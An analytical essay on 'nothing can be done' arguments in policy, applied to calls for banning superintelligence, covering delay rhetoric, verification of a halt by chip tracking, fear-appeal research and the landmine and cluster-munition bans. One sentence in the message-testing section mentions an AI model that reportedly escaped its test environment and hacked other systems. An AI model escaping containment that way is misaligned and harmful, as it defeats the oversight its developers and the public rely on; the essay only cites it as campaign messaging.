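| Attack (medium) | Dispute the evidence, warn of hidden costs, or discredit the advocates | Opponents link a little-known group to an unpopular one |
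| Placation (medium) | Appoint a committee, point to past achievements, recruit the group's members, or postpone action | Officials agree that the issue is valid but say they lack the means to deal with it |
| Threats (high) | Threaten advocates with political, economic or legal harm | A company threatens to sue the organizers of a campaign |

Claiming that no feasible solution exists is a form of postponement, which is a type of placation. Officials accept that the problem is real but say they lack the money, time, staff or technology to solve it. This leaves them in a weaker position than ignoring the issue would, because they can no longer deny the problem. But they avoid a fight with the advocates, as U.S. Steel's executives did in Gary.

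Politicians can't easily admit that a problem is hopeless. Capella quotes the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who wrote that "confessions of impotence are not acceptable" and that people expect leaders to act. A minister is therefore more likely to say "not yet" or "we are already dealing with it" than "never". A researcher who searched speeches for the word "unsolvable" would probably miss most uses of the "nothing can be done" argument.

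The book's seven case studies include the failure of national health insurance to reach the US federal agenda and the efforts of minority neighborhoods in Texas to get clean water. Medium-cost strategies were the most common, and none of the cases involved threats. But all seven concern issues that stayed off an agenda, so they can't show how often these strategies fail.

### Futility and surrender

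Opponents can keep a problem off the agenda by arguing that the proposed solution would change nothing, even if they don't claim that the problem is unsolvable. The economist Albert Hirschman called this argument the futility thesis in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of two centuries of arguments against reform. One of his examples is the claim that welfare programs for the poor mainly benefit the middle class. The other two standard arguments he identified are that a reform will make the problem worse (perversity) and that it will endanger an earlier achievement (jeopardy).

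Hirschman noticed that the futility and perversity arguments conflict, because a reform that has no effect can't also make matters worse. Opponents often use both anyway. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (2016) describes how tobacco companies exaggerate the costs of a proposed policy and dismiss its benefits. *Corporate political activity in the context of unhealthy food advertising restrictions* (2021) applies the same model to companies that opposed limits on food advertising across London's transport network. The model classifies companies' arguments, but researchers have to check separately whether the companies' predictions were right.

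Hirschman pointed out that reformers have a futility argument too. They may say history is on their side, so resisting them is useless. People who call progress in AI inevitable are making the same kind of argument.

More recently, *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli, Levi and colleagues, 2020) listed 12 arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it. It sorted them into four groups, one of which is called "surrender". According to a summary of the paper, this group contains two arguments: "change is impossible", which presents the necessary changes as politically or socially unrealistic, and "doomism", which holds that it is already too late to prevent severe effects. Lamb (2020), in *How ‘discourses of delay’ are used to slow climate action*, notes that people who argue for delay may accept that the problem is serious.

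People can make either argument sincerely. Someone who is terrified of climate change may say it is too late because they believe it. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, adds that people who want action can also delay it, for instance by insisting on nothing less than transformational change.

The claim that alignment is impossible sounds like doomism, but it amounts to surrender only if people also believe that nobody can stop superintelligence from being built. That second belief is a version of "change is impossible".

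### Two claims from the car industry

Californian regulators twice heard from car companies that a requirement was infeasible. The companies were wrong the first time and right the second.

A 1960 California law required exhaust controls on new cars starting about a year after a state board certified two workable devices. The car companies said they could not fit such controls before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the board certified four devices, all from outside manufacturers, so the 1966 models would need exhaust controls. About two months later, the car companies announced that they could equip the 1966 models with their own systems. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest car companies and their trade association of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. They settled the case that year without admitting the conspiracy.

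In 1990 California's air regulator required that 2% of the cars the largest carmakers offered in the state in 1998 be zero-emission. In practice this meant electric cars, and the companies said the batteries would not be good enough. A panel of independent battery experts appointed by the regulator concluded in 1995 that advanced batteries would not be ready in time, and in 1996 the regulator dropped the 1998 requirement. Better batteries came later, and by 2023 about a quarter of new cars sold in California were zero-emission models. The companies were right about 1998, but it would have been wrong to conclude that electric cars would never work.

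### Telling a tactic from an honest judgement

The companies had a financial interest in avoiding the requirement both times, so outsiders' findings are more useful for telling the two cases apart. In 1964 other manufacturers, which would profit if the devices worked, showed that they did. In 1995 experts chosen by the regulator agreed with the industry. A claim of infeasibility deserves more trust when people without the same stake, or with the opposite one, reach the same conclusion.

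Another check is to ask objectors what would show that the policy is feasible, and whether they would then support it. Someone who wants the policy but doubts that it can work should be able to name a condition, and has a reason to support research that might meet it. Someone using feasibility as a tactic will tend to find a new obstacle when the first one disappears. This check is only a guide, because sincere people can also have several objections, and an objection raised cynically can still be factually correct.

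Legislators can also write the condition into the law. The requirement in California's 1960 law took effect once two devices worked, whoever had made them, so officials didn't have to decide whether the car companies were sincere. But a badly chosen condition can block a policy indefinitely. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it, which gives each of them a veto, and it has never entered into force.

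### Who says that an AI ban would not work?

The claim that alignment is impossible does little to help people who want AI development to continue, because it invites a ban. They are better off arguing that alignment is achievable but a halt is not. The usual objections to a halt are that nobody could enforce it and that China would keep developing AI.

In April 2023, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed a six-month pause, saying it would benefit China. The same month, Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, questioned whether every country would agree to stop. In a *New York Times* interview in May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. None of the three objected that alignment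 was impossible.

These remarks combine two of Hirschman's arguments. If China builds superintelligence anyway, an American halt does not prevent it (futility), and the United States also loses its lead (jeopardy). Both arguments apply mainly to a halt by one country and are much weaker against an agreement that binds both, provided each can check that the other is complying.

Supporters of such an agreement reply that the hardware is hard to hide. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialized chips in data centers that can use as much electricity as a city. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines for making them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of their training runs,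 and inspectors would check whether the records accounted for the snapshots on a sample of chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 proposal for a halt, also relies on tracking chips. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and prohibit some research. The proposal acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist and that advances in AI could make it less effective. The second weakness is serious because developers need less computing power to reach a given ability as methods improve, so a hidden data center could be smaller. Inspectors would also find it much harder to detect research than to count chips. Verification is probably easiest early on, so waiting could eventually make the claim of infeasibility true.

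### Would a rival have any reason to stop?

The other reply is that China would have its own reasons to stop. How strong they are depends on whether its leaders think alignment will work, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose two countries each choose whether to build a superintelligence or halt. If both halt, each gets 0. If one is first to build an aligned superintelligence, it gets 10 and its rival gets -20. If the superintelligence is misaligned, each gets -100, whoever builds it. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

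| Chance that alignment works | If the rival halts | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Build: 4.5; halt: 0 | Build: −9.75; halt: −24 |
| 50% | Build: −45; halt: 0 | Build: −52.5; halt: −60 |
| 0% | Build: −100; halt: 0 | Build: −100; halt: −100 |

If both countries think alignment has a 95% chance of working, each does better by building regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer a mutual halt to a race. An agreement to halt would then need penalties as well as inspections. At 50%, a country wants to build only if its rival is building, so reliable inspections might be enough. At 0%, building never helps. With these payoffs, a country whose rival has halted would build only if it thought alignment had at least about a 91% chance of working.

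The objection that China would not stop is therefore strongest if Chinese leaders are confident about alignment or don't believe in the danger. It would be much weaker if both governments became convinced that nobody could align a superintelligence, though each would still need some assurance that the other was convinced too.

There is little public evidence about China's position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody should accelerate without working brakes. That suggests some interest in limits, but a speech is easy to make, and Chinese companies have continued to build more capable models.

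When someone argues that China would not stop, a legislator could ask whether that person would support a halt that China had joined under inspection. If the answer is yes, the person has a reason to support negotiations and verification research. Otherwise, they have a different objection, perhaps about the benefits people would give up, and ought to make it openly.

### "Already banned" in the United Kingdom

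A government can also decline to act by saying that it has already acted. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said during the Labour Party's 2026 conference that the country had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the UK lacked the energy and data centers to build one, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so he saw no need for a new bill. No country had a law specifically on superintelligence at the time.

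John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, answered that Narayan was overstating the position under English law. Developers may train a model on their own or licensed material. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and copyright owners usually have to sue to enforce their rights. The law therefore makes training expensive and legally risky but does not forbid it.

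Gregor Schmid, a partner at Taylor Wessing, pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI as the closest test in the UK courts. The picture agency dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. British copyright law may therefore do little about a system trained abroad, even though British people could still use it or be harmed by it.

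The shortage of data centers isn't a ban either, and the government has been trying to end it. A plan published in January 2025 aimed to increase the country's public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. Narayan's answer resembles what Cobb and Ross call placation, because it uses existing measures as a reason not to adopt new ones. Narayan may sincerely have thought those measures were enough. But if the UK gets its data centers and a developer licenses its training data, neither of Narayan's reasons will apply. Narayan did not say whether the government would then support a ban.

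## Do hopeless messages make people and politicians disengage?

People who oppose a rule may say that nothing can be done to get officials to drop the subject. Campaigners who say that nobody can align a superintelligence want officials to take up the subject, but they may also be giving them bad news without a remedy. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested how people react to frightening messages. Most of their experiments are about health, and many use students, so the results may not apply to legislators or to AI.

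### Threat and efficacy

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte published an influential account of these reactions called the extended parallel process model. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat worries them, they then judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

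According to the summary in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026), people who see a serious threat and a workable response try to control the danger, for instance by planning to get vaccinated. Those who see a serious threat but no workable response try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the risk or rejecting the message.

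A legislator who hears that alignment is impossible learns about the threat, but not whether a ban would prevent it (response efficacy) or whether she could get one passed (self-efficacy). The model predicts that the warning will make her more likely to act if she thinks a ban would work. But if she believes China would build superintelligence anyway, the warning gives her a reason to avoid thinking about the threat.

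### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Meta-analyses of fear appeals, which are frightening messages meant to change behavior, usually report Cohen's d. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If d is 0.3, the average person who got the frightening message scored higher than about 62% of the comparison group.

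*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 people and found that frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behavior. The data supported the claim that warnings work less well if they don't assure people that the recommended action works or that they can carry it out, but not the stronger claim that such warnings backfire. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones.

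Leaving out a remedy is different from saying it doesn't work. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. They measured how much more people intended to follow the advice, or followed it, after a fear appeal than after a milder message or none.

| What the frightening message said about the remedy | Comparisons | Effect (d) |
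|---|---|---|
| It works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Nothing | 60 | 0.18 |
| It may not work | 17 | 0.23 |

Messages had roughly twice the effect when they said that the remedy works. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy did no worse than messages that didn't say whether it works. This surprised Bigsby and Albarracín, who had expected doubt to discourage people, but they warn against drawing conclusions from so few comparisons. Researchers rarely test messages that cast doubt on a remedy, probably because they consider it unethical to persuade people that they can't protect themselves.

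The doubts in these messages were also mild. One was that people could still catch HIV while using a condom, which is true, but condoms are still well worth using. The message "nobody can make this safe, ever" is much bleaker, so the table can't show how people would react to it.

### Does threat work only when there is a remedy?

Witte's model predicts, more specifically, that a stronger threat helps when efficacy is high and does nothing, or harms, when efficacy is low. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behavior. In these, a stronger threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy mattered only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). They concluded that nobody should use threatening messages without first showing in a pilot study that the campaign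 raises efficacy.

Other reviews give the interaction less support. Bigsby and Albarracín list a 2007 meta-analysis by de Hoog and colleagues that found interactions of only 0.09 to 0.14 between threat and response efficacy, none statistically significant. Tannenbaum and colleagues' average is also hard to reconcile with the idea that threat has no effect without a remedy.

People's prior knowledge may explain part of the disagreement. Smokers who see a frightening advertisement with no advice still know that quitting would help. Experiments in which researchers deliberately weakened the case for the remedy are therefore a better test. The table gives four examples from Tannenbaum and colleagues' data.

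| Recommended action | People compared | Effect of the threat when the case for the action was weak or missing | Effect of the threat when the case was strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using condoms | 30 and 30 | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Getting help for bulimia | 22 and 22 | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| Quitting smoking | 277 and 278 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Getting a tetanus vaccine | 45 and 47 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

All the studies except the tetanus one fit Witte's model. The bulimia result looks like a backfire, but with 22 people it could easily be due to chance. In the smoking study, the largest of the four, the threat had no effect unless the message also made a good case for quitting, which is a kind of neglect but not denial.

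When Bigsby and Albarracín looked only at frightening messages in experiments that varied efficacy, they found that messages with a remedy worked better than those with a weak remedy or none. The effect size was 0.79, which is large, based on 19 comparisons with 2,166 people. So there is fairly good evidence that a warning works better with a credible remedy than without one, but the evidence that a warning without a remedy does harm is poor.

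Superintelligence differs from all these topics because nobody can take private precautions against it, the way a person can get a vaccine against a disease. The recommended action therefore has to be political. The closest category in Bigsby and Albarracín's data is the environment and social concerns, with 11 comparisons and an effect of only 0.06. Fear appeals may do little when the remedy depends on other people.

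### Dire messages about the climate

Climate change is a better comparison for AI, because individuals can't solve it alone and some people deny that it exists. The best-known experiments are in Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They thought that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just, since innocent people will suffer for what others have done. People who hold that belief strongly may find it easier to doubt global warming than to give up the belief.

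The first experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* involved 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley. They rated how strongly they agreed that the world is fair, then read a news-style article about global warming that ended with either catastrophe or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed the world is fair became more skeptical about warming after the catastrophic ending and less skeptical after the hopeful one. Students who held this belief weakly did not become more skeptical.

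For the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer recruited 45 participants online. Half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", which were meant to bring a just world to mind, and the other half unscrambled sentences with the opposite message. After both groups saw dire messages about global warming, skepticism was 29% higher in the just-world group, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. This supports the explanation, but it can't show what difference a solution makes, because nobody in this experiment saw a hopeful version of the messages.

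These samples are too small to settle much. With about 22 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.85 or more. If the true effect were 0.3, as is typical of fear appeals, the experiment would miss it about five times in six. Small experiments that do detect an effect also tend to exaggerate it. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), both original researchers agreed that their studies had been underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people in total. Campaigners therefore shouldn't cite the 2011 result as an established fact, though the hypothesis is worth testing.

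### Fatalism, hope and endings

Larger and more recent climate experiments show smaller effects, and negative messages sometimes increase engagement. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one meant to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, more than any other. But none of the 11 got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several led them to do less.

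If the same is true of AI, a hopeless message could produce a lot of talk and little effort. People could easily mistake the talk for success because posts and searches are easy to count. The equivalent in a legislature would be hearings that don't lead to a vote.

Some experiments suggest that pessimism can motivate people more than hope. In 2016, the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported that an optimistic message about progress in reducing carbon emissions weakened people's motivation to cut them, because it made the risk seem smaller. In 2020, Brandi Morris and colleagues found that climate appeals with pessimistic endings produced more emotional arousal and a stronger sense of risk than those with optimistic endings. The pessimistic endings also produced some increase in people's belief that their actions would matter, which is the opposite of what a theory of despair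 predicts.

"Hopeful" messages in these studies include both good news that the problem is shrinking, such as emissions having stopped rising, and descriptions of something that would help with a continuing problem, such as a carbon tax. Witte's model gives no reason to expect the good news to prompt action, since it lowers the perceived threat. Reassurance about alignment research could likewise make the problem look less urgent, so a campaigner who wants to give legislators hope about superintelligence should talk about a workable remedy instead.

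Other studies found little or no effect. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, by Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, repeated a 2018 experiment in which a threatening climate message had raised young adults' sense of risk and willingness to engage in activism. Neither effect appeared in the repeat, which used the same materials and a similar sample. *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis*, a pair of studies from 2025, rewrote a scientific climate report to put more emphasis on what people can do. The changes had little effect on readers' intentions or sense of control, apart from modest improvements among Democrats who read a version in a journalistic format.

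Perhaps a few sentences about efficacy do little to change views formed over years of hearing about climate change. Most people have already decided what they think about it. Fewer have settled views about superintelligence, so a message might influence them more, but a later message might just as easily reverse the effect.

### Disliking the remedy

So far this section has covered remedies that people would welcome if they believed in them. People may also dislike a remedy so much that they come to doubt the problem. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this in four studies, including three experiments with samples of 120 to 188 people.

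In one experiment, participants read the same forecast of global warming paired with different remedies. IFLScience reports that 22% of Republicans agreed that the world would warm as much as scientists expected when the remedy was taxation or government regulation, compared with 55% when it was new technology promoted through the free market. The remedy made no such difference to Democrats.

The study on crime found the same tendency among people on the left. When the proposed solution to violent home break-ins was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how common the break-ins were. Troy Campbell said in Duke University's release (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

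Logically, a remedy's politics have no bearing on how much the planet will warm. People often use survey answers to express an attitude rather than report a belief, and Campbell and Kay's participants may have been expressing their dislike of regulation. A legislator who denies a problem in public will vote the same way whether or not the denial is sincere, but one who doesn't mean it may change sides quickly once a more acceptable remedy appears.

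This gives a different explanation for why people neglect problems presented without a technical fix. If alignment is impossible, a ban is the obvious remedy, and a listener who hates bans can anticipate that conclusion before anyone states it. That listener may then decide that alignment is feasible after all. A poll would show that people who oppose regulation are more optimistic about alignment, but it wouldn't show which opinion came first.

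### Experiments on officials

Few experiments use elected officials or civil servants, and none seems to have compared officials told that a problem can be solved with officials told that it can't. The closest is probably a 2021 study of Brazilian mayors by the economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues. They told a random group of mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters.

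Evidence that a remedy works can apparently lead officials to act. But mayors already knew and cared about unpaid taxes, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a remedy makes officials notice a problem they would otherwise ignore. The letters were also cheap, and an expensive and controversial remedy might have had a much smaller effect.

There is better evidence that politicians interpret facts in line with their preferences. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish local politicians to interpret figures on the performance of public and private service providers. Politicians often misread figures that went against their views on privatization, and giving them more evidence made this worse. This suggests that politicians are susceptible to the kind of motivated reasoning involved in solution aversion, and that a longer briefing may not correct it. The experiment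 did not test solution aversion itself.

Politicians differ from the students in most fear-appeal studies in ways that could make them more or less likely to disengage. They have more power to act, which ought to raise self-efficacy, and staff who can look for a remedy. But they also hear alarming warnings every week and may have become good at setting them aside. Lawmakers' comments after campaigners' briefings on superintelligence are useful evidence, but without a comparison group they can't replace an experiment.

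### Message tests on AI

Several groups have tested messages about AI on the public. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages, so they saw each message about three times on average.

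Of the six themes, jobs came first and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children. However, the ranking doesn't show that a message about extinction puts people off. The method only compares messages with one another, so the lowest-ranked theme could still be more persuasive than no message.

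With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also lower the average. Excluding a line about an AI therapist that did poorly, for example, raises the mental health theme's score to about zero. The themes differed in many ways besides how hopeless they sounded, so the test can't show whether existential risk did badly because it seemed unsolvable, remote or unbelievable.

Trippenbach and colleagues blame the poor showing partly on people's tendency to avoid thinking about death. This explanation draws on terror management theory. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions on the 89 samples in which the message explicitly mentioned death, and found no support for any of them. The other explanations, that people underestimate exponential growth and respond less to dangers outside their own experience, may be better. Jobs were a more popular theme, but they also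 presented a problem of efficacy. Focus group participants who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A British trial got a similar result with a different method. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and reported the results in March 2026. It scored the harms by how willing people were to act on them. Environmental damage scored 100 and human extinction 14, the lowest. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This trial also varied the harm, not whether readers learned of a remedy.

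Warnings about extinction don't seem to crowd out other worries. In experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that such warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 where people turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. A case for safety guardrails appealed to men and women, and to conservatives and liberals. It began with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and then raised the possibility of catastrophe. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to mention extreme risks, but the focus groups can't show how much of the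 appeal came from the guardrails and how much from the order of the story.

The closest test of the question about remedies is a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford by Johanna Roniger, who gave 1,200 Americans articles about AI risk with different emotional tones. Fear was associated with a stronger sense of risk and more support for pausing AI development. Believing that regulation would be effective seemed to matter even more than fear for support for AI regulation. These findings are correlations within an experiment, because the articles, which Roniger wrote, differed in more than tone, and the analysis relied partly on participants' own reports of their emotions. Roniger calls some of the analysis exploratory.

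If the pattern holds, a plausible explanation is that a pause is simple, and a frightened person can see at once how it would help. "Regulation" could mean almost anything, so people need a reason to think it would work. A ban on superintelligence is also simple, so a frightening message might need less explanation to win support for a ban than for a licensing scheme.

Roniger also found that Republicans saw more risk from AI than others did but supported regulating it less. This only partly fits Campbell and Kay's account of solution aversion, because these Republicans disliked the remedy but did not deny the problem. Perhaps people start to deny a danger only after politicians have fought over the remedy for years, as they have with climate change. In that case, concern about AI among people who dislike regulation might fall if a ban became a partisan cause.

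### What happens when the warning comes with a ban?

Adding a call for a ban to the warning that alignment is very hard gives listeners something to do. Those who are open to prohibition can support a bill instead of having to choose between fear and avoidance. But the call for a ban makes the whole message less welcome to listeners who dislike prohibition, and they may start to question whether alignment is really so hard.

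Which effect is larger depends on the audience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a legislature would take the bare warning seriously. Adding a proposal for a ban raises this to 50% among members open to bans and lowers it to 15% among the rest. The proposal then increases overall attention if more than about 43% of members are open to bans. Losing the others may matter little if they would never have voted for a ban, but it could matter a lot if they would have supported something milder, such as research funding or a duty to report dangerous tests.

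A ban also helps only listeners who think it would work. If a speaker says that alignment is impossible and calls for a ban, but then admits that other countries would probably ignore it, he has raised the threat and undermined the remedy. Witte's model implies that listeners need practical details, such as how inspectors would find large data centers, before their fear leads to action. A legislator also needs something she can do herself, such as co-sponsoring a bill, since she can't deliver an international agreement alone.

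Campbell and Kay's experiment offers limited support for the idea that campaigners could win over opponents of a ban by describing it in friendlier terms, because they changed the remedy itself and not just its wording. The equivalent for AI would be something like making developers fully liable for harm and requiring them to buy insurance, which a conservative might accept more readily than a ban. But if alignment is impossible, liability would not be enough, since nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

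## When has the lack of a technical fix led to a ban?

Governments have sometimes banned dangerous technologies that nobody could make safe. In the two best-documented cases, mines and cluster munitions, manufacturers offered a technical fix, people checked how it performed in war, and a ban followed. Other bans rested more on judgement than on measurement, and several attempts at a ban failed.

### Mines that destroy themselves

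An anti-personnel mine can still explode decades after a war when somebody steps on it or touches it. Since the 1970s, manufacturers have fitted some mines with fuses that blow them up after a set time. If these fuses were reliable enough, armies could keep using mines and farmers could return to their fields soon after a war.

In May 1996 governments wrote this fix into the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. According to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *HL Deb 08 May 1996 vol 572 cc14-5WA* (1996), 90% of activated mines had to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup had to disable nearly all the rest within 120 days. Armies could still use long-lived mines inside fenced and marked minefields.

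The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had examined such fuses in a study published that year, *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* The ICRC wanted a reliability of 99.6%, the level humanitarian clearance teams achieve. With anything less, teams would have to search the land as slowly as if every mine were live. A few mines, or even a rumor of them, can drive people out of a district. In Mozambique, the village of Mapulenge, the center of a community of about 10,000, stood empty for four years. A team then spent three months clearing it and found four mines.

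On paper, the 1996 standard required reliability above 99.6% after 120 days. The ICRC objected that mines would not perform that well in war. A US contractor clearing land in Kuwait after the 1991 Gulf War had reported about 1,700 mines whose self-destruct fuses failed to work on time. Manufacturers calculated reliability from the mine's parts, but soldiers under stress drop mines from the wrong height or set the fuse incorrectly.

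The US Defense Department has claimed a much better record. The Heritage Foundation's *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, which argues against the ban, cites a self-destruct reliability of 99.99% from proving-ground tests of about 67,000 mines. At that rate, 1,700 failures would mean US forces had scattered 17 million mines. Iraq, which mined Kuwait far more heavily than US forces did, laid an estimated 9 million. Unless the contractor's count was badly wrong, the mines failed to self-destruct much more often in the war than in the tests.

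More reliable fuses would not have answered all of the ICRC's objections. A self-destructing mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child while it is live. Poor armies would probably keep buying cheap, long-lived mines. The world had an estimated 100 million of these in stock, and no government had proposed a way to enforce production standards.

According to the United Nations record of the conference, the American delegate, Michael Matheson, called the new rules "a significant advance". Global Policy Forum reports that the ICRC called the decisions on mines "woefully inadequate".

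### From a failed compromise to the 1997 ban

More than 40 states wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines by the time Canada invited them to a meeting in Ottawa in October 1996. There, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the other governments by asking them to sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Fourteen months later, 121 governments did so (Maslen and Herby, 1998, *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*). At an earlier ICRC meeting, experts had generally agreed that a total ban would be best, partly because it is easier to control than a restriction, but some thought it unrealistic.

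Maslen and Herby, who were in the ICRC's delegation at the final negotiations in Oslo, explain how the procedure helped. The CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. In Oslo, only states that had endorsed the aim of a ban could vote, and a two-thirds majority could settle a dispute.

Australia proposed an exemption for mines whose effects could be limited to combatants. The other delegations rejected it, partly because they did not think anyone had or was developing such a mine. They also rejected an American request for an exception that would have covered Korea, and the United States did not join the ban.

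Landmines seemed less useful than armies had assumed, which helped the case for a ban. According to the ICRC's study, one US division expected to need 18 hours to break through Iraq's minefields in 1991 and took two. But this view was contested, and the ICRC's own panel of military experts had unanimously called mines effective in 1994.

The ban reduced the number of countries using mines, but it has lost members where the threat of war is greatest. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the treaty binds 162 countries. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left, citing the security situation in their region. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on February 20, 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

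Ukraine has announced that it is suspending the treaty, though the treaty doesn't allow suspension. A member can withdraw with six months' notice, but a member at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. Russia never joined and has used mines widely in Ukraine. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, the most in five years.

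The five countries left because they feared Russia, not because anyone had invented a safe mine. But the old fix, a mine that deactivates itself, still has some appeal. In June 2025 the president of the ICRC (2025) felt it necessary to say that no mine is safe, including this kind.

### The M85 bomblet in Lebanon

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that scatters many small bomblets. Bomblets that fail to explode, called duds, lie on the ground and endanger civilians much as mines do. Manufacturers offered the same kind of fix, a bomblet that destroys itself if its main fuse fails. The best-regarded example was the Israeli-designed M85, for which most sources claimed a failure rate below 1%.

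When governments began negotiating a treaty in Oslo in February 2007, some wanted to exempt bomblets like the M85. They suggested banning only cluster munitions without a self-destruct device, or those with a failure rate above a fixed limit such as 1%.

King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, compared the claim with how the bomblets performed in southern Lebanon, where Israel used them in 2006. They estimated from surveys and clearance records that about 10% had failed. At the three sites with the best data, the rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. They didn't count cases where a container failed to open properly, so the true rates may have been higher.

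The damage to the duds explains why a backup fuse helped so little. Many bomblets had been crushed as they left the shell, struck by fragments, or damaged by excessive spin. In some, the ribbon that helps arm the bomblet had torn off or never opened. A bomblet that never arms can't explode on impact or destroy itself later.

A backup is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the main device. Suppose two fuses each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. If the same damage always disables both, they fail together 10% of the time and the backup adds nothing.

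Testers had missed this because they fired the bomblets at hard ground, which sets off the main fuse, so they learned little about the backup. In Norway's 2006 test firings, only slightly more than 1% of the bomblets had failed.

King and colleagues also argued that a treaty with a failure-rate limit would be unworkable because nobody could accurately assess whether a country was complying. Even a low failure rate leaves many duds, since cluster munitions scatter so many bomblets. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* estimates that a 1% rate would still have left roughly 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon.

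These researchers were not neutral. The Norwegian government, which was leading the treaty talks, paid for the work, and Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian group that campaigned for the treaty, published it. But the team included a former British Army bomb disposal officer and the chief scientist of Norway's defense research institute, and they based their estimates on named strike sites that others could visit.

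A witness discussing "technical fixes" before a Canadian parliamentary committee similarly contrasted good test results with failures in Lebanon (testimony on openparliament.ca). The witness found the UN's 40% failure rate for cluster munitions there hard to believe, and estimates made soon after a war do vary a great deal.

### What the study changed

Norwegian People's Aid's *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* calls the study pivotal in shaping the negotiations. The organization has an obvious interest in that view, and the movement towards a ban began earlier. Norway suspended its use of cluster munitions in May 2006 and Belgium passed the first national ban in June, both before the war in Lebanon, according to a Human Rights Watch timeline. The study probably had more influence on which weapons the treaty covered than on whether there was a treaty at all.

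The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which negotiators agreed on in Dublin in May 2008, bans bomblets like the M85. Borrie (2009) mentions in *Unacceptable Harm* that France withdrew a self-destructing bomblet of its own in connection with signing.

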